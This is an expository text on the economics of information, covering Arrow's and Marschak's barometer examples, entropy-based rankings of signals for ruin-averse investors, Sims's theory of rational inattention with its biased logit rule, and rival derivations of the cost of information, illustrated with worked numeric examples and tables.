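*The Demand for Information and the Distribution of Income* (Arrow, 1986) shows how much the value of information changes with other attitudes to risk. Suppose a dollar on the right state returns a dollar, a dollar on the wrong state is lost, and the two states have probabilities of 90% and 10%. The entropy is 0.469 bits whatever the investor's attitude to risk. An investor with logarithmic utility would pay up to 28% of their wealth to know the state. A risk-neutral investor, who would otherwise put everything on the likelier state, would pay up to 10%. An investor who cares only about the worst outcome, and would otherwise split the money equally, would pay up to 50%.

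Even with logarithmic utility, a bit has no fixed dollar value. In the same kind of investment, perfect information about two equally likely states is worth half of a person's wealth, whether that is $1,000 or $1 million. But a report usually costs the same however much the reader has to invest. Morris (1974), in *The Logarithmic Investor's Decision to Acquire Costly Information*, therefore finds a level of wealth below which an investor with logarithmic utility should not buy information at a fixed cost.

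Arrow used the same reasoning to explain why wealth is more unequal than earnings. If the states follow a normal distribution and each unit of precision costs the same, richer people buy more precise forecasts, and the expected rate of return rises with the square root of initial wealth. Someone with 100 times as much to invest would earn ten times the rate of return. Arrow said this was not credible, and suggested that the rich have better-paid uses for their time.

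### The two barometers

Marschak's traveller can only fly or stay, each with fixed consequences, and cannot spread money over the states. This example again uses the 80/80 and 100/50 barometers, named for the percentages of good and of deadly weather that they predict correctly, and a 10% chance of deadly weather. Death lowers utility by 1 unit, and a missed appointment lowers it by m.

| Policy | Chance of missing the appointment | Chance of death | Expected loss |
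|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | m |
| Always fly | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fly if the 80/80 barometer reads high | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.26m + 0.02 |
| Fly if the 100/50 barometer reads high | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05m + 0.05 |

The 80/80 barometer reads low in 20% of good weather and 80% of deadly weather, so it reads low 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26). Its expected loss, 0.26m + 0.02, is smaller than the 100/50 barometer's, 0.05m + 0.05, when m is below 0.03/0.21, or one-seventh. It is also smaller than the loss from always staying at home, m, when m is above 0.02/0.74, or 1/37. A traveller who thinks death is between 7 and 37 times as bad as missing the appointment should therefore use the 80/80 barometer, and one who thinks it is more than 37 times as bad should never fly.

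To count the bits, write h(x) for the entropy of an event with probability x, and subtract from the entropy of the reading what remains of it once the weather is known:

80/80: h(0.26) − h(0.2) = 0.827 − 0.722 = 0.105 bits

100/50: h(0.05) − 0.1 × h(0.5) = 0.286 − 0.1 = 0.186 bits

The instrument with fewer bits is more useful throughout the range from 1/37 to 1/7. Capacity, which does not depend on the prior, is no better as a basis for choosing between the instruments. It is 0.278 bits for the 80/80 barometer and 0.322 bits for the other. Marschak later compared a messenger who loses half of all "yes" messages but never a "no" with one who garbles about one in six messages of either kind. Their capacities are roughly equal, but he saw no reason why they should cost the same or suit the same code.

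A gambler who bets on the weather at fair odds, by contrast, should always choose the 100/50 barometer. Capital grows at 0.186 doublings per bet with it and at 0.105 with the 80/80 barometer. Nearly nine-tenths of the growth with the 100/50 barometer comes from the 5% of days when it reads low. The gambler then knows the weather will be deadly and can multiply the whole stake by ten, while a traveller who sees the same reading can only stay at home. The safety of flying on a high reading matters most to the traveller, who then faces a 2.7% risk of death with the 80/80 barometer and a 5.3% risk with the 100/50 barometer.

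Entropy is also the same whether an event has a probability of 10% or 90%, so a perfect forecast carries 0.469 bits in both cases. Marschak pointed out in *Entropy, Economics, Physics* (1974) that the gain from perfect information need not be symmetric in this way. If missing an appointment counts as a loss of 1 and death as a loss of 10, a perfect forecast is worth 0.9 to a traveller when the probability of deadly weather is 10%. It is worth only 0.1 when the probability is 90%, because the traveller would nearly always stay at home anyway.

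Buying several barometers can reverse the traveller's choice between the two kinds. With death ten times as bad as a missed appointment, one 80/80 barometer leaves an expected loss of 0.46 and one 100/50 barometer a loss of 0.55. A second, independent 80/80 barometer doesn't reduce the loss, because the traveller gains nothing when the two disagree. A second 100/50 barometer reduces it to 0.325. Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith proved in 2002 that with enough independent copies of two signals, all decision-makers with a finite number of actions generally agree on which is better. Their ranking depends on how fast the chance of error falls as copies accumulate, a rate given by a relative entropy rather than by the mutual information in a single copy.

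### Investors who fear ruin

A person with logarithmic utility is only one kind of investor. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2011), in *Entropy and the value of information for investors*, a paper published in 2013, recover entropy as a ranking for a much wider class. They make three main assumptions:

- Investors are ruin-averse, which means that the utility of having nothing is minus infinity. They refuse any investment with a chance of total loss, however small.
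- Relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike putting a given share of their wealth at risk, does not fall as wealth rises. Together with ruin aversion, this means that it is at least 1 at every level of wealth, and 1 is its value for logarithmic utility.
- No available investment has a positive expected return under the prior, and investors may always keep their money. Without news, then, nobody has a reason to invest.

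They rank one signal above another if, at any price at which every such investor would turn down the better signal for every permitted set of investments, all of them would turn down the worse one too. The result is a complete ranking, and it coincides with mutual information. The proof depends on the investor with logarithmic utility, who is the least risk-averse in the class and will pay the most. With all permitted investments on offer, this investor buys a signal carrying I bits as long as its price is no more than

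W(1 − 2^(−I))

For bets on the traveller's weather, the limit is 7% of wealth for the 80/80 barometer and 12% for the 100/50 barometer.

A seller can use the ranking to find which signal could fetch the highest price from somebody in the class. Some investors in the class may still prefer a signal with fewer bits, although Cabrales and colleagues describe one of their examples as if every investor preferred the signal with more. Suppose good and bad weather are equally likely, and a barometer shows the truth a quarter of the time and otherwise goes blank. It carries 0.25 bits, and the 80/80 barometer carries 0.278. An investor with logarithmic utility would pay up to 15.9% of their wealth for the barometer that goes blank and 17.5% for the other. An investor with utility −1/W, who is also ruin-averse, would pay up to 12.5% for the one that goes blank and only 10% for the other. More cautious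 investors place a higher value on occasional certainty.

Without ruin aversion, the number of bits does not determine even the highest price. A risk-neutral investor who may not go into debt would pay 37.5% of their wealth for the 80/80 barometer in the same weather. The same investor would pay only 33% for a barometer that shows the truth half the time and is blank otherwise, although it carries more information (0.5 bits).

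The paper gives an example in which, without the restriction on investments, a signal that carries fewer bits is worth more. Three states are equally likely. One signal reveals whether the third state has occurred and carries 0.92 bits. Another almost reveals whether the first state has occurred and carries 0.79 bits. Someone who wins a prize for correctly guessing whether the first state has occurred will be right 29 times in 30 with the 0.79-bit signal and two times in three with the 0.92-bit signal. This guess is not a permitted investment, because it pays something even without a signal.

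Ruin aversion is the hardest assumption to accept. Arrow argued that utility must be bounded, since otherwise people would accept absurd gambles, and that relative risk aversion must therefore fall below 1 at very low wealth. This contradicts ruin aversion and also rules out logarithmic utility. The assumption is more plausible for a fund whose managers would lose everything if the fund failed than for a household with wages to fall back on. The ranking also depends on the prior. Cabrales and colleagues prove that their approach cannot yield an index that works for all priors. The two barometers illustrate why, since their order by bits changes when the probability of deadly weather is 90% instead of 10%.

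The same three economists later ranked information purchases, each consisting of a signal and its price. In their ranking, if someone accepts one purchase, anyone who is uniformly less risk-averse will accept any purchase that ranks higher. The index again uses relative entropy, but it measures how far the prior departs from the posterior, whereas mutual information measures how far the posterior departs from the prior. So even among investors, the right formula depends on which comparison one wants to make.

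In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (2019), Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica asked which measures of information equal its value in at least one decision problem. They found that a large family does, including the expected fall in entropy. In the problem that matches entropy, a person assigns a probability to every outcome and receives the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the one that occurs. The statistician I. J. Good proposed paying forecasters this way in 1952. Marschak knew of the proposal and noted that entropy measures a forecaster's best incentive only under very special conditions.

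## The theory of rational inattention: choice through a limited channel

Christopher Sims measured the cost of information in bits, while its value still depended on the decision. Like Marschak's traveller, the people in his theory have a prior and a utility function. The traveller can only use the hotel's barometer, but they can design any barometer they like, at a cost that depends on how many bits of information it provides.

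### Slow responses to free news

The theory grew out of a puzzle in macroeconomics. Prices and spending respond slowly and smoothly to changes in the wider economy, yet they also move erratically for unrelated reasons. Economists had explained the slow response by menu costs (the expense of changing a price), other adjustment costs, and delays in the arrival of news. In *Rational Inattention: A Research Agenda*, Sims (2006) repeats his complaint from papers in 1998 and 2003 that these explanations fit both facts only with elaborate assumptions that are hard to connect to observation or intuition. For instance, an adjustment cost large enough to slow a firm's response to interest rates should also smooth out the erratic movements in its prices and spending.

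Sims proposed that the news is available but people do not take it in. Matějka and Sims (2011), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*, observe that on most days most people do not look up interest rates and fine-tune their checking account balance, though anyone with an internet connection easily could. If a person resembles a channel with a small capacity, only a little news gets through at a time, and it arrives with errors. This single assumption accounts for both the slowness and the erratic movements. Sims (2010), in *Rational Inattention and Monetary Economics*, described the approach as still at an early stage but thought it promised a unified explanation of several frictions and delays in macroeconomics and finance.

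Sims (2003) showed in *Implications of rational inattention* that a capacity limit can play much the same role in standard models as a cost of adjustment. The policy implications differ because adjustment costs make rapid change harmful in itself, while a limit on attention does not. With limited attention, however, high inflation may force people to give prices attention that they could have used for something else.

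Part of the theory's appeal comes from Shannon's coding theorem, which shows that a channel's capacity alone limits the rate at which it can carry information, whatever the channel is made of. An economist who accepts the analogy therefore does not need to know how the brain processes information. In the theory, the errors people make depend on which errors hurt them most, a point Sims considered central. He criticised several early users of the theory for assuming that errors follow a normal distribution instead of deriving their form from people's aims.

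### One signal for each action

In the simplest version of the theory, a person makes a single decision. They start with prior probabilities P(x) for the states x, choose a signal structure of any form, see a signal, and pick an action y with utility U(y,x). Information costs λ per nat.

Signals can be dropped from the problem because the decision-maker needs only one for each action. Woodford (2008), in *Inattention as a Source of Randomized Discrete Adjustment*, considers a firm that must decide whether to review its price. Suppose the firm receives a market report with ten possible findings, six of which would lead to a review. A report with only two findings, "review" and "leave it", would produce the same decisions with fewer bits.

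The same argument works for any number of actions. If two different signals lead to the same action, merge them into one. The action is still the best response and the expected payoff is the same. But the belief after the merged signal is an average of the two earlier beliefs, and an average belief has more entropy than the separate beliefs have on average, so the merged signal carries less information and costs less. At the optimum, then, each action goes with a single posterior. Choosing what to learn and how to respond amounts to choosing P(y|x), the probability of each action in each state, to maximise

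E[U(y,x)] − λ·I(x;y)

To solve this, compare two actions, y and z, in a given state x. Shifting a little probability from z to y gains U(y,x) − U(z,x). It also raises the cost of information, at a rate of λ times the difference between ln[P(y|x)/P(y)] and ln[P(z|x)/P(z)], where P(y) is the probability of choosing y averaged over all states. At the optimum the gain equals the extra cost for every pair of actions in use. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, show that the solution is

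P(y|x) = P(y)·exp[U(y,x)/λ] / N(x)

where N(x) is the sum of P(z)·exp[U(z,x)/λ] over all actions z, and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This is a logit rule with a bias. The rule adds a fixed term, α(y) = λ ln P(y), to each action's payoff, and this term depends on how often the person chooses that action overall. If all the options look alike beforehand, the biases are equal and cancel, which leaves the plain logit rule. Economists already used the plain rule widely in studies of transport, trade and voting. One standard derivation assumes that people value each option with a random error that follows the "extreme value" distribution, but Matějka and McKay note that nobody had a clear economic or psychological reason for that distribution. In their derivation, the randomness comes from the cost of paying attention, though the exact formula depends on measuring that cost by mutual information.

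The formula is not a full solution because it depends on the overall probabilities P(y), which are part of the person's strategy. For each action y, let T(y) be the prior-weighted average of exp[U(y,x)/λ]/N(x) over the states x. A strategy that follows the rule is optimal if T(y) equals 1 for every action the person ever takes and is at most 1 for the others. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) established the second half of this condition in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*. Engh (2026) extended the main results to arbitrary sets of choices, and Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition*, extended the optimality conditions to costs other than mutual information.

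### Guessing between two states

Suppose a person must guess which of two equally likely states is true. A correct guess pays 1, a wrong guess pays nothing, and λ is 0.5. The two guesses are equally attractive beforehand, so the plain logit rule applies, and the probability of a correct guess is e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Information, bits | Cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
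| Learn nothing | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Learn the best amount | 88% | 0.47 | 0.164 | 0.717 |
| Learn everything | 100% | 1 | 0.347 | 0.653 |

Going from 88% to certainty would add 0.12 to the expected payoff and 0.18 to the cost. If the prize doubles, it is worth learning more, and accuracy rises to 98%. (In an experiment that Caplin and Dean reported in 2013, people responded less to such incentives than the model implies.)

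If the first state instead has a prior probability of 70%, the person still learns until the posterior for one of the states is 88% and then guesses that state, but now guesses the first state 76% of the time. Reaching the same posteriors takes less information, 0.35 bits instead of 0.47. Learning everything would be worth 0.695, slightly less than the 0.7 from guessing the first state without looking. Once the prior passes 88%, the person learns nothing and always guesses the first state. At a prior of 90%, for instance, T for guessing the second state is 0.86, below 1, so that guess is never worth making.

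Maćkowiak and colleagues apply the biased logit rule to an employer, and the numbers above show how much the bias can matter. Suppose 70% of applicants from one group and 30% from another are suitable for a job. The employer gains 1 by hiring a suitable applicant or rejecting an unsuitable one, and λ is still 0.5. A suitable applicant from the first group then has a 96% chance of being hired, compared with 70% for one from the second group. If the employer instead had to use a fixed test that is right 88% of the time, it would do best to follow the result for both groups, and suitable applicants from either would have an 88% chance of being hired. The difference arises because the employer chooses what to look for, and looks mainly for reasons to accept people from the first group and reject people from the second.

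### Options that nobody considers

Suppose the person in the two-state guess can also choose a sure payment of 0.7. This beats a blind guess, which is worth 0.5, but with equal priors the person never takes it, because learning a little and then guessing is worth 0.717. If the sure payment rises above 0.717, the person always takes it and learns nothing about the state. Caplin and colleagues show that rationally inattentive people generally choose from a consideration set, a part of the full menu, and never take the other options. Marketing researchers and some economists had already assumed that buyers choose this way, but in rational inattention the set follows from the payoffs, the prior and the cost of information.

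Adding an option can also make an existing one more popular. Suppose state A has a probability of 75% and state B 25%. A safe option pays 0.5, and a gamble pays 1 in state B and nothing in state A. With λ at 0.5, the person takes the safe option without learning anything about the state. If a bet that wins 2 in state A and loses 2 in state B is added, the stakes are high enough to make learning about the state worthwhile, and someone who learns that it is probably B does best by taking the gamble. The gamble's share of choices rises from zero to 25%. Matějka and McKay use this kind of case to prove that no random utility model, in which people maximise a utility that contains random errors, can always reproduce rationally inattentive behaviour.

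The theory also avoids an old objection to the plain logit rule. In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out that the rule handles near-identical options badly. His example was a choice between recordings of classical music, but the usual version has a traveller who is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the plain rule gives each option a probability of one-third, so the traveller takes the train less often even though the new bus differs only in colour. A rationally inattentive traveller who knows the buses are the same has no reason to tell them apart, and still takes the train half the time.

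Matějka and McKay extend the example to two buses whose speeds can differ. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, with a payoff of 1, or slow, with a payoff of 0, and the train pays 0.5 for certain. As the correlation between the buses' speeds falls, it becomes more likely that at least one is fast, and the traveller concentrates more on finding out which. When λ is 0.4 and the correlation is below about −0.31, the traveller never takes the train, even though the chance that both buses are slow can be as high as 17%.

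### How closely to watch a moving target

Most of Sims's early examples concerned quantities, such as prices and spending, that can take any value. Suppose a manager sets a price y, and the ideal price is a·x, where x is a change in costs that follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Missing the ideal price by a distance d loses r·d². With losses of this form and a normal prior, the best signal is x itself plus normally distributed noise, so the manager only has to decide how much noise to tolerate. Let attention, ξ, be the share of the prior variance that the signal removes. The manager minimises the sum of the expected loss and the information cost,

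ra²σ²(1 − ξ) + (λ/2)·ln[1/(1 − ξ)]

and the solution is

ξ = max(0, 1 − λ/(2ra²σ²))

With λ = 1 and ra²σ² = 2, attention is 0.75 and the manager uses 1 bit. On average the price moves by three-quarters of the ideal amount, because the manager knows the signal is noisy and gives some weight to the prior. If the variance of costs halves, attention falls to 0.5 and the manager uses half a bit. At a quarter of the original variance, attention falls to zero. The expected loss from mistakes is 0.5 in all three cases, so when costs vary less, the manager uses less attention and is no more accurate.

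An information cost proportional to the number of bits also exaggerates differences between products. Suppose the ideal price of a second product moves half as much as the first's when costs change. With full information, its actual price would also respond half as strongly. But ra²σ² is only 0.5 for the second product, so with the per-bit cost its price doesn't respond at all.

Sims (2003) used a fixed limit on capacity instead of a cost per unit. The two are equivalent for a single unchanging problem, because every limit corresponds to some cost at which a person would choose to learn exactly that much, but they differ once the environment changes. *Signal Extraction and Rational Inattention* (Luo and Young, 2014) compares both with an older model in which people receive signals whose noise has a fixed variance. The table applies the three assumptions to the manager's problem, with the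 noise and capacity set so that all three begin at 0.75.

| Variance of costs | Attention, fixed cost per bit | Attention, fixed capacity | Attention, fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A quarter | 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Data from a period of constant variance therefore cannot distinguish the three, but their predictions would differ under a policy that stabilises the economy. Woodford prefers a cost per unit, since people have far more attention than they give to any one task and could always move some from one task to another. Whether a model produces an effect can depend on this choice. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a model in which trouble in one financial market spreads to another because investors with a fixed capacity shift attention away from the healthy market. With a constant cost per bit, the two markets would be independent.

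One of the theory's best-known results, from a 2009 paper by Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, depends on a different restriction, that a firm pays attention separately to changes in its own conditions and changes in the whole economy. If its own conditions have ra²σ² = 2 and the economy's have 0.5, with λ = 1, the firm follows its own conditions with attention of 0.75 and ignores the economy. This would explain how individual prices can move often while the general price level barely responds to monetary policy. But a firm that could design any signal would track the sum of the two changes, since only the sum affects its ideal price, and would respond to both with the same attention, 0.8. Maćkowiak and colleagues acknowledge that separate signals depart from the pure theory, but reply that results are similar when firms watch figures such as sales, wage bills and productivity, because firms then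 prefer the figures that mostly reflect their own conditions. The result therefore depends on what firms' accounts contain as well as on limited attention.

When decisions repeat, noise in a firm's information delays its response. Suppose the ideal price follows a random walk, in which each change is independent of earlier ones, and a firm takes in 0.21 bits about it every quarter. On average, the firm's price then closes 25% of the remaining gap each quarter, completing 68% of the adjustment after four quarters and 90% after eight. Sims set out to explain this slow, smooth response, along with the erratic movements that each firm's own noise produces. He conceded that the theory can explain much of the slowness in the data only if people devote a small part of their information capacity to following the economy.

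In the dynamic model, the decision-maker also considers future decisions when choosing what to attend to. If past values of the ideal price help to predict its future values, the best signal includes some information about them even though they no longer affect profit. Maćkowiak and colleagues report that the logit rule also holds in dynamic problems with general payoffs, except that the bias towards each action depends on the person's earlier actions.

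### Prices that jump between a few values

In grocery stores, a price often stays the same for weeks, drops, and then returns to exactly its old level. Menu costs explain why the price stays the same but not why it returns, since a shop that has paid to change a price should be free to choose any new one and would be unlikely to choose the old one by chance.

Sims found a possible answer in his 2006 paper while working on saving. A person divides uncertain wealth between spending now and spending later, and would spend exactly half of it now if attention were free. Wealth lies between 0 and 1, with larger amounts more likely. With logarithmic utility and λ at 0.5, Sims's computer solution had the person spend 0.4 72% of the time and only certain other amounts otherwise, even though wealth could take any value. Sims compared such people to shoppers who have to put a few things back at the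 checkout, or who buy $10 worth of gasoline without working out how many gallons that is.

Matějka and Sims proved that this was not an artifact of the computation. In their proof, a person must choose an action as close as possible to an unknown target, which lies in a bounded range, and the loss rises smoothly with distance. T(y) must equal 1 at every action the person uses. In this problem T is so smooth that if it equalled 1 at infinitely many points within a bounded range, it would equal 1 everywhere. But T is below 1 far outside the target's range, where every action is a bad one, so the person uses only a finite number of actions. Jung, Kim and colleagues published a later version of this result in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems* (2019).

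A rationally inattentive shop may keep its price unchanged when its costs move and change it by mistake when they don't, even though changing a price is free. If very large shocks are rare but possible, the shop's best strategy can be to ignore everything except those shocks. If this theory is right, researchers would be wrong to assume that the shop fully reconsidered its position every time it changed its price, or that long periods without a change mean changing prices is expensive.

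The theory's prediction of the exact number of prices is less reliable. Matějka and Sims work through a case in which the target follows a normal distribution and the best actions cover the whole line. If targets more than three standard deviations from the mean are impossible, which removes about 0.3% of the probability, the best strategy uses just three actions. With a slightly lower information cost, it uses five. A shopkeeper could hardly know whether such extreme targets are impossible or only very rare, and would probably lose little by acting on the wrong assumption. Matějka and Sims note that visibly different strategies can be almost equally good. The theory explains why a few prices may be enough, but in such cases a seller has only a weak incentive to use exactly those few.

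Saint-Paul (2010), in *A "quantum" approach to rational inattention*, objects to the randomness. If people see their income without error but their spending depends on it randomly, they must produce the noise themselves, and the theory does not count the information needed to do so. In Saint-Paul's model, people instead sort the states into groups and take one fixed action for each group. The information used is then the entropy of the action, and behaviour is lumpy but not random. In the two-state guess, a person could learn only everything or nothing, so the best net payoff would be 0.653 instead of 0.717.

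Woodford's account of the noise largely answers the objection when perception is involved. Psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that people often give different answers when they compare the same two stimuli on different occasions. The noise therefore comes from the nervous system, and nobody has to generate it. The account is less convincing when someone reads a number off a screen, though they may still misremember the number or fail to think through what it implies.

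### Solving a harder problem with less attention

The theory assumes that people cannot keep exact track of their own bank balance, but that they use their limited attention optimally. Working out what to pay attention to also takes attention, which the model leaves out. When Sims solved his saving problem with 16 possible levels of spending and 31 of wealth, the solution required choosing 345 numbers, which took a desktop computer of the time about 11 minutes.

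Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the theory describes people who act *as if* they had solved the problem. Someone who makes the same kind of decision many times can work out a good strategy once, learn one from experience, or find one by chance. A manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows where on the page to look, and a driver knows where to look for road signs. But if the car in front punctures a tyre and spins out of control, the driver is unlikely to immediately pick out exactly the facts that matter most. On this view, the theory fits repeated decisions with plenty of available information better than new, quick, one-time decisions.

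The reply is reasonable for shopkeepers and personnel managers but weaker for some of the theory's most ambitious uses. For example, Maćkowiak and colleagues use rational inattention to explain why people prepare too little for rare events such as a financial crisis or a pandemic. Hardly anyone can learn by repetition how much attention such events deserve.

The theory does not require prior beliefs to be correct, but mistaken beliefs do more harm than in a model with fixed signals because they also misdirect attention. In the two-state guess, a person who is wrongly 90% sure of one state will not gather any information and so will not discover the mistake.

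### Wiring, processing and investigation

In the 2006 paper, Sims separated the human processing of available information from the "wiring" that delivers it, such as subscriptions, telephone lines and internet connections. Bits are a reasonable measure for both, but the cost per bit is very different, and a firm cannot use a fibre-optic cable in place of the person who turns prices into decisions. For most people, wiring costs little and processing is the main expense. For a financial firm with a large staff trading in many markets, wiring may cost as much as processing or more.

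Sims's theory covers only facts that are already available, not investigations that produce new ones. Sims imagined the head of a drug company who could order a clinical trial of a new medicine, ask a focus group which of two packages it prefers, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If the two answers to each question are equally likely, each answer yields 1 bit, but Sims saw no use in treating these bits as drawing on a single limited capacity. Maćkowiak and colleagues repeat his example of an oil prospector, who has to pay to drill a test well because no cheaper, vaguer signal is available. Marschak's sampling example, in which the cost of near-certainty grows much faster than the number of bits, also involves producing new facts. Marschak and Sims therefore agree about the cost of producing facts.

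The distinction rules out some uses in finance. Several early models gave investors a cost per bit for reducing their uncertainty about a share's return, which implied that they could approach certainty by paying closer attention. Sims objected that professional investors are mostly uncertain about things that are not freely available, and that other investors could not get close to certainty at such a cost per bit either.

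Sims also objected that these models limited investors' attention to everything except market prices. An exact price can have infinitely many digits, so observing it without error requires infinite capacity. Prices in these models also reflect what other investors know, so investors receive unlimited information through what Sims called a back door. Maćkowiak and colleagues defend the assumption in some financial applications as a way to represent prices as easier to follow than other news. In the purest form of the theory, however, people also choose how closely to look at prices.

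Dropping the assumption is hard because, in standard models, prices balance supply and demand only if buyers and sellers know the prices. Sims pointed out that real markets have shops, wholesalers, inventories, cash and credit cards, which let people trade while knowing prices and quantities only roughly. Few economic models gave these an explicit role, and in 2006 he expected realistic models of whole markets of inattentive people to take some time to develop.

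## Derivations of the cost of information, Shannon's and its rivals

The cost of λ per nat in rational inattention is an assumption about people, which economists have tried to derive from simpler assumptions about how people learn. They arrive at this cost when information comes in a particular form, and at different costs when it comes in other forms.

### Counting questions

Suppose people learn by asking yes-or-no questions that each cost the same. Someone who chooses the questions well needs, on average, about as many as the entropy of the answer in bits. Each digit of Shannon's four-letter code answers one such question: first whether the letter is A, then whether it is B, then whether it is C. Bloedel and Zhong (2020), in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*, similarly interpret mutual information as roughly the lowest average cost of describing a signal when every binary digit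 costs the same.

Entropy only roughly matches the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to learn an outcome, because questions come in whole numbers. An event with a 90% chance of happening has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but finding out whether it happened takes one question. With two independent events like this, a person can first ask whether both turned out the likely way, and 81% of the time no further question is needed. Grouping events this way lowers the average to 0.65 questions per event for groups of two and 0.53 for groups of three.

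Partial knowledge is harder to acquire. In the two-state guess with λ at 0.5, the person acquired 0.47 bits and was right 88% of the time. But a single question settles a guess completely, so someone who asks it 47% of the time and otherwise guesses blindly will be right only about 74% of the time. Reaching 88% with an average of 0.47 questions per guess requires encoding many guesses together, so Marschak's objection about delay applies here too.

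The argument also assumes that the answer to every question is already available and that all answers cost the same. Bloedel and Zhong therefore agree with Sims that the argument supports mutual information as a cost of processing information, but not of producing it.

### Learning in stages

Another derivation does without codes. Suppose that learning something in stages costs the same, on average, as learning it all at once, so that a person who reads a summary and then the full report pays no more or less than one who reads only the report. Cost functions with this property have the form

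C = E[F(posterior)] − F(prior)

where F is a convex function of beliefs and is the same for every prior. The summary costs the expected change in F from the prior to the intermediate belief, the report costs the change from there to the final belief, and the intermediate term cancels. Economists call these costs uniformly posterior-separable. Mutual information is the case in which F is minus the entropy.

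Bloedel and Zhong give a reason to expect such costs. A person who is free to choose how to learn will replace a step with a series of steps whenever the series costs less, so the cost that matters is what remains after all such savings. They prove that if this remaining cost is smooth enough, it has the form above. However, the savings produce a cost of this form only if learning by many tiny steps costs no more than learning in one step, and all ways of taking tiny steps cost the same. A fixed fee for every survey would break that condition.

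The argument about stages allows choices of F other than entropy, such as the sum of the squared probabilities. Suppose a voter thinks a candidate is equally likely to be on the left, in the centre or on the right, and then learns whether the candidate is on the right. With squared probabilities, this costs 1/3. If the voter had already been almost certain that the candidate was not in the centre, but still put the chance of the right at one-third, the same discovery would cost about 4/9. With mutual information, it costs 0.92 bits in both cases, because the voter learns nothing about the split between left and centre, and so that split does not affect the cost. Bloedel and Zhong prove that, among uniformly posterior-separable costs that stay finite, only mutual information has this property.

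Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, start from data on how often people choose each action in each state, instead of from costs. They require that a small change in the prior leave the posteriors unchanged, as in the two-state guess, where the person stopped at 88% whether the prior was 50% or 70%. They also require that merging states leave behaviour unchanged if each action has the same payoff in all of them. Anyone who has a posterior-separable cost and whose choices meet both conditions acts as if that cost were Shannon's. A 2019 version of the paper calls the Shannon model an ideal form of choice with limited attention. It is ideal in that people can ignore irrelevant distinctions at no information cost, which requires someone to have arranged the information so that they can.

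*Entropy-Regularized Inference* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025) assumes that a forecaster's score depends only on the probability given to what happened, that honest reporting gives the best expected score, and that scoring a coarse forecast and then its refinement gives the same total as scoring the detailed forecast. Only the logarithmic score meets all three conditions, and it leads to mutual information as the measure of a forecasting rule's complexity. This is a good argument about how to grade forecasts, but it does not establish that a forecaster's effort rises in proportion to mutual information.

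### States that look alike

Merging states causes the best-known difficulty with Shannon's cost. Suppose a screen shows 100 balls, each red or blue. One task is to tell whether 49 or 51 are red, and another is to tell whether 10 or 90 are. If the two possibilities in each task are equally likely, both tasks involve 1 bit of uncertainty. With a prize of 1 and λ at 0.5, the theory predicts 88% accuracy in both, but most people could do the second at a glance and would have to count for the first.

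In *The Cost of Information* (2018, published in 2023), Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz consider a person who must say which of two colours is more common among 100 dots. If every possible number of blue dots is equally likely, Shannon's cost implies that the person does no better with 99 blue dots than with 51, because it treats these numbers as labels with no distance between them.

Sometimes it is reasonable to treat the possible states as mere labels, as Shannon's measure does. Suppose national income per head is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 20,000 to 80,000. By Shannon's measure, finding out whether it is above 50,000 costs the same as finding out whether it is even. That is about right for someone reading the figure in a newspaper, since the last digit is as easy to read as the first. But statisticians measuring national income can routinely tell whether it is above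 50,000, while finding out whether it is even is practically impossible.

### Paying for evidence

Pomatto and colleagues set out to price the statisticians' work. They assume that two independent signals cost as much together as they do separately, and that a signal which arrives only half the time costs half as much. They also assume that equally informative signals cost the same and that small changes in a signal do not make its cost jump. The only costs that satisfy all of this have the form

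C = Σ βᵢⱼ D(μᵢ‖μⱼ), over all pairs of states i and j

where μᵢ gives the probabilities of the signals in state i, D is relative entropy, and βᵢⱼ is the difficulty of telling i from j when i is true. They call this the log-likelihood-ratio cost. The weights need not be symmetric, so finding one black swan can be cheaper than establishing that all swans are white.

When the states are numbers, two more assumptions fix the weights. The difficulty of telling two numbers apart depends only on the distance between them, and a measurement with a given error costs the same whatever values are possible. It follows that βᵢⱼ = κ/(i − j)², where κ is a constant, so a signal that tells two numbers apart with accuracy p costs

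[2κ/(i − j)²] · (2p − 1) · ln[p/(1 − p)]

At 80% accuracy, telling 49 balls from 51 costs 0.416κ, about 1,600 times the 0.00026κ it costs to tell 10 from 90. A person with κ = 1 and a prize of 1 for a correct answer would choose to be right 62% of the time in the first task and 99.97% of the time in the second. On the same scale, learning whether national income per head is an even number costs more than 6,000 times as much as learning whether it is above $50,000.

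The additivity assumption also removes the upper limit that Shannon's measure puts on the cost of becoming certain. Suppose a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, and either side is equally likely to be the favoured one. Pomatto and colleagues calculate that under Shannon's measure, watching an unlimited number of tosses costs 3.6 times as much as watching one, whereas under theirs, watching 100 tosses costs 100 times as much.

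Stephen Morris and Philipp Strack derived the same formula for two states from a sampling model that dates back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. In the model, a person watches a noisy stream of evidence, pays for every minute, and stops when sure enough. Marschak's statistician, who had to decide whether a mean was +0.1 or −0.1, fixed the sample size in advance. The table also shows the average sample size the statistician would need if able to stop early.

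| Accuracy | Information, bits | Observations, fixed sample | Average observations, stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 71 | 42 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 541 | 225 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 955 | 345 |
| 100% | 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

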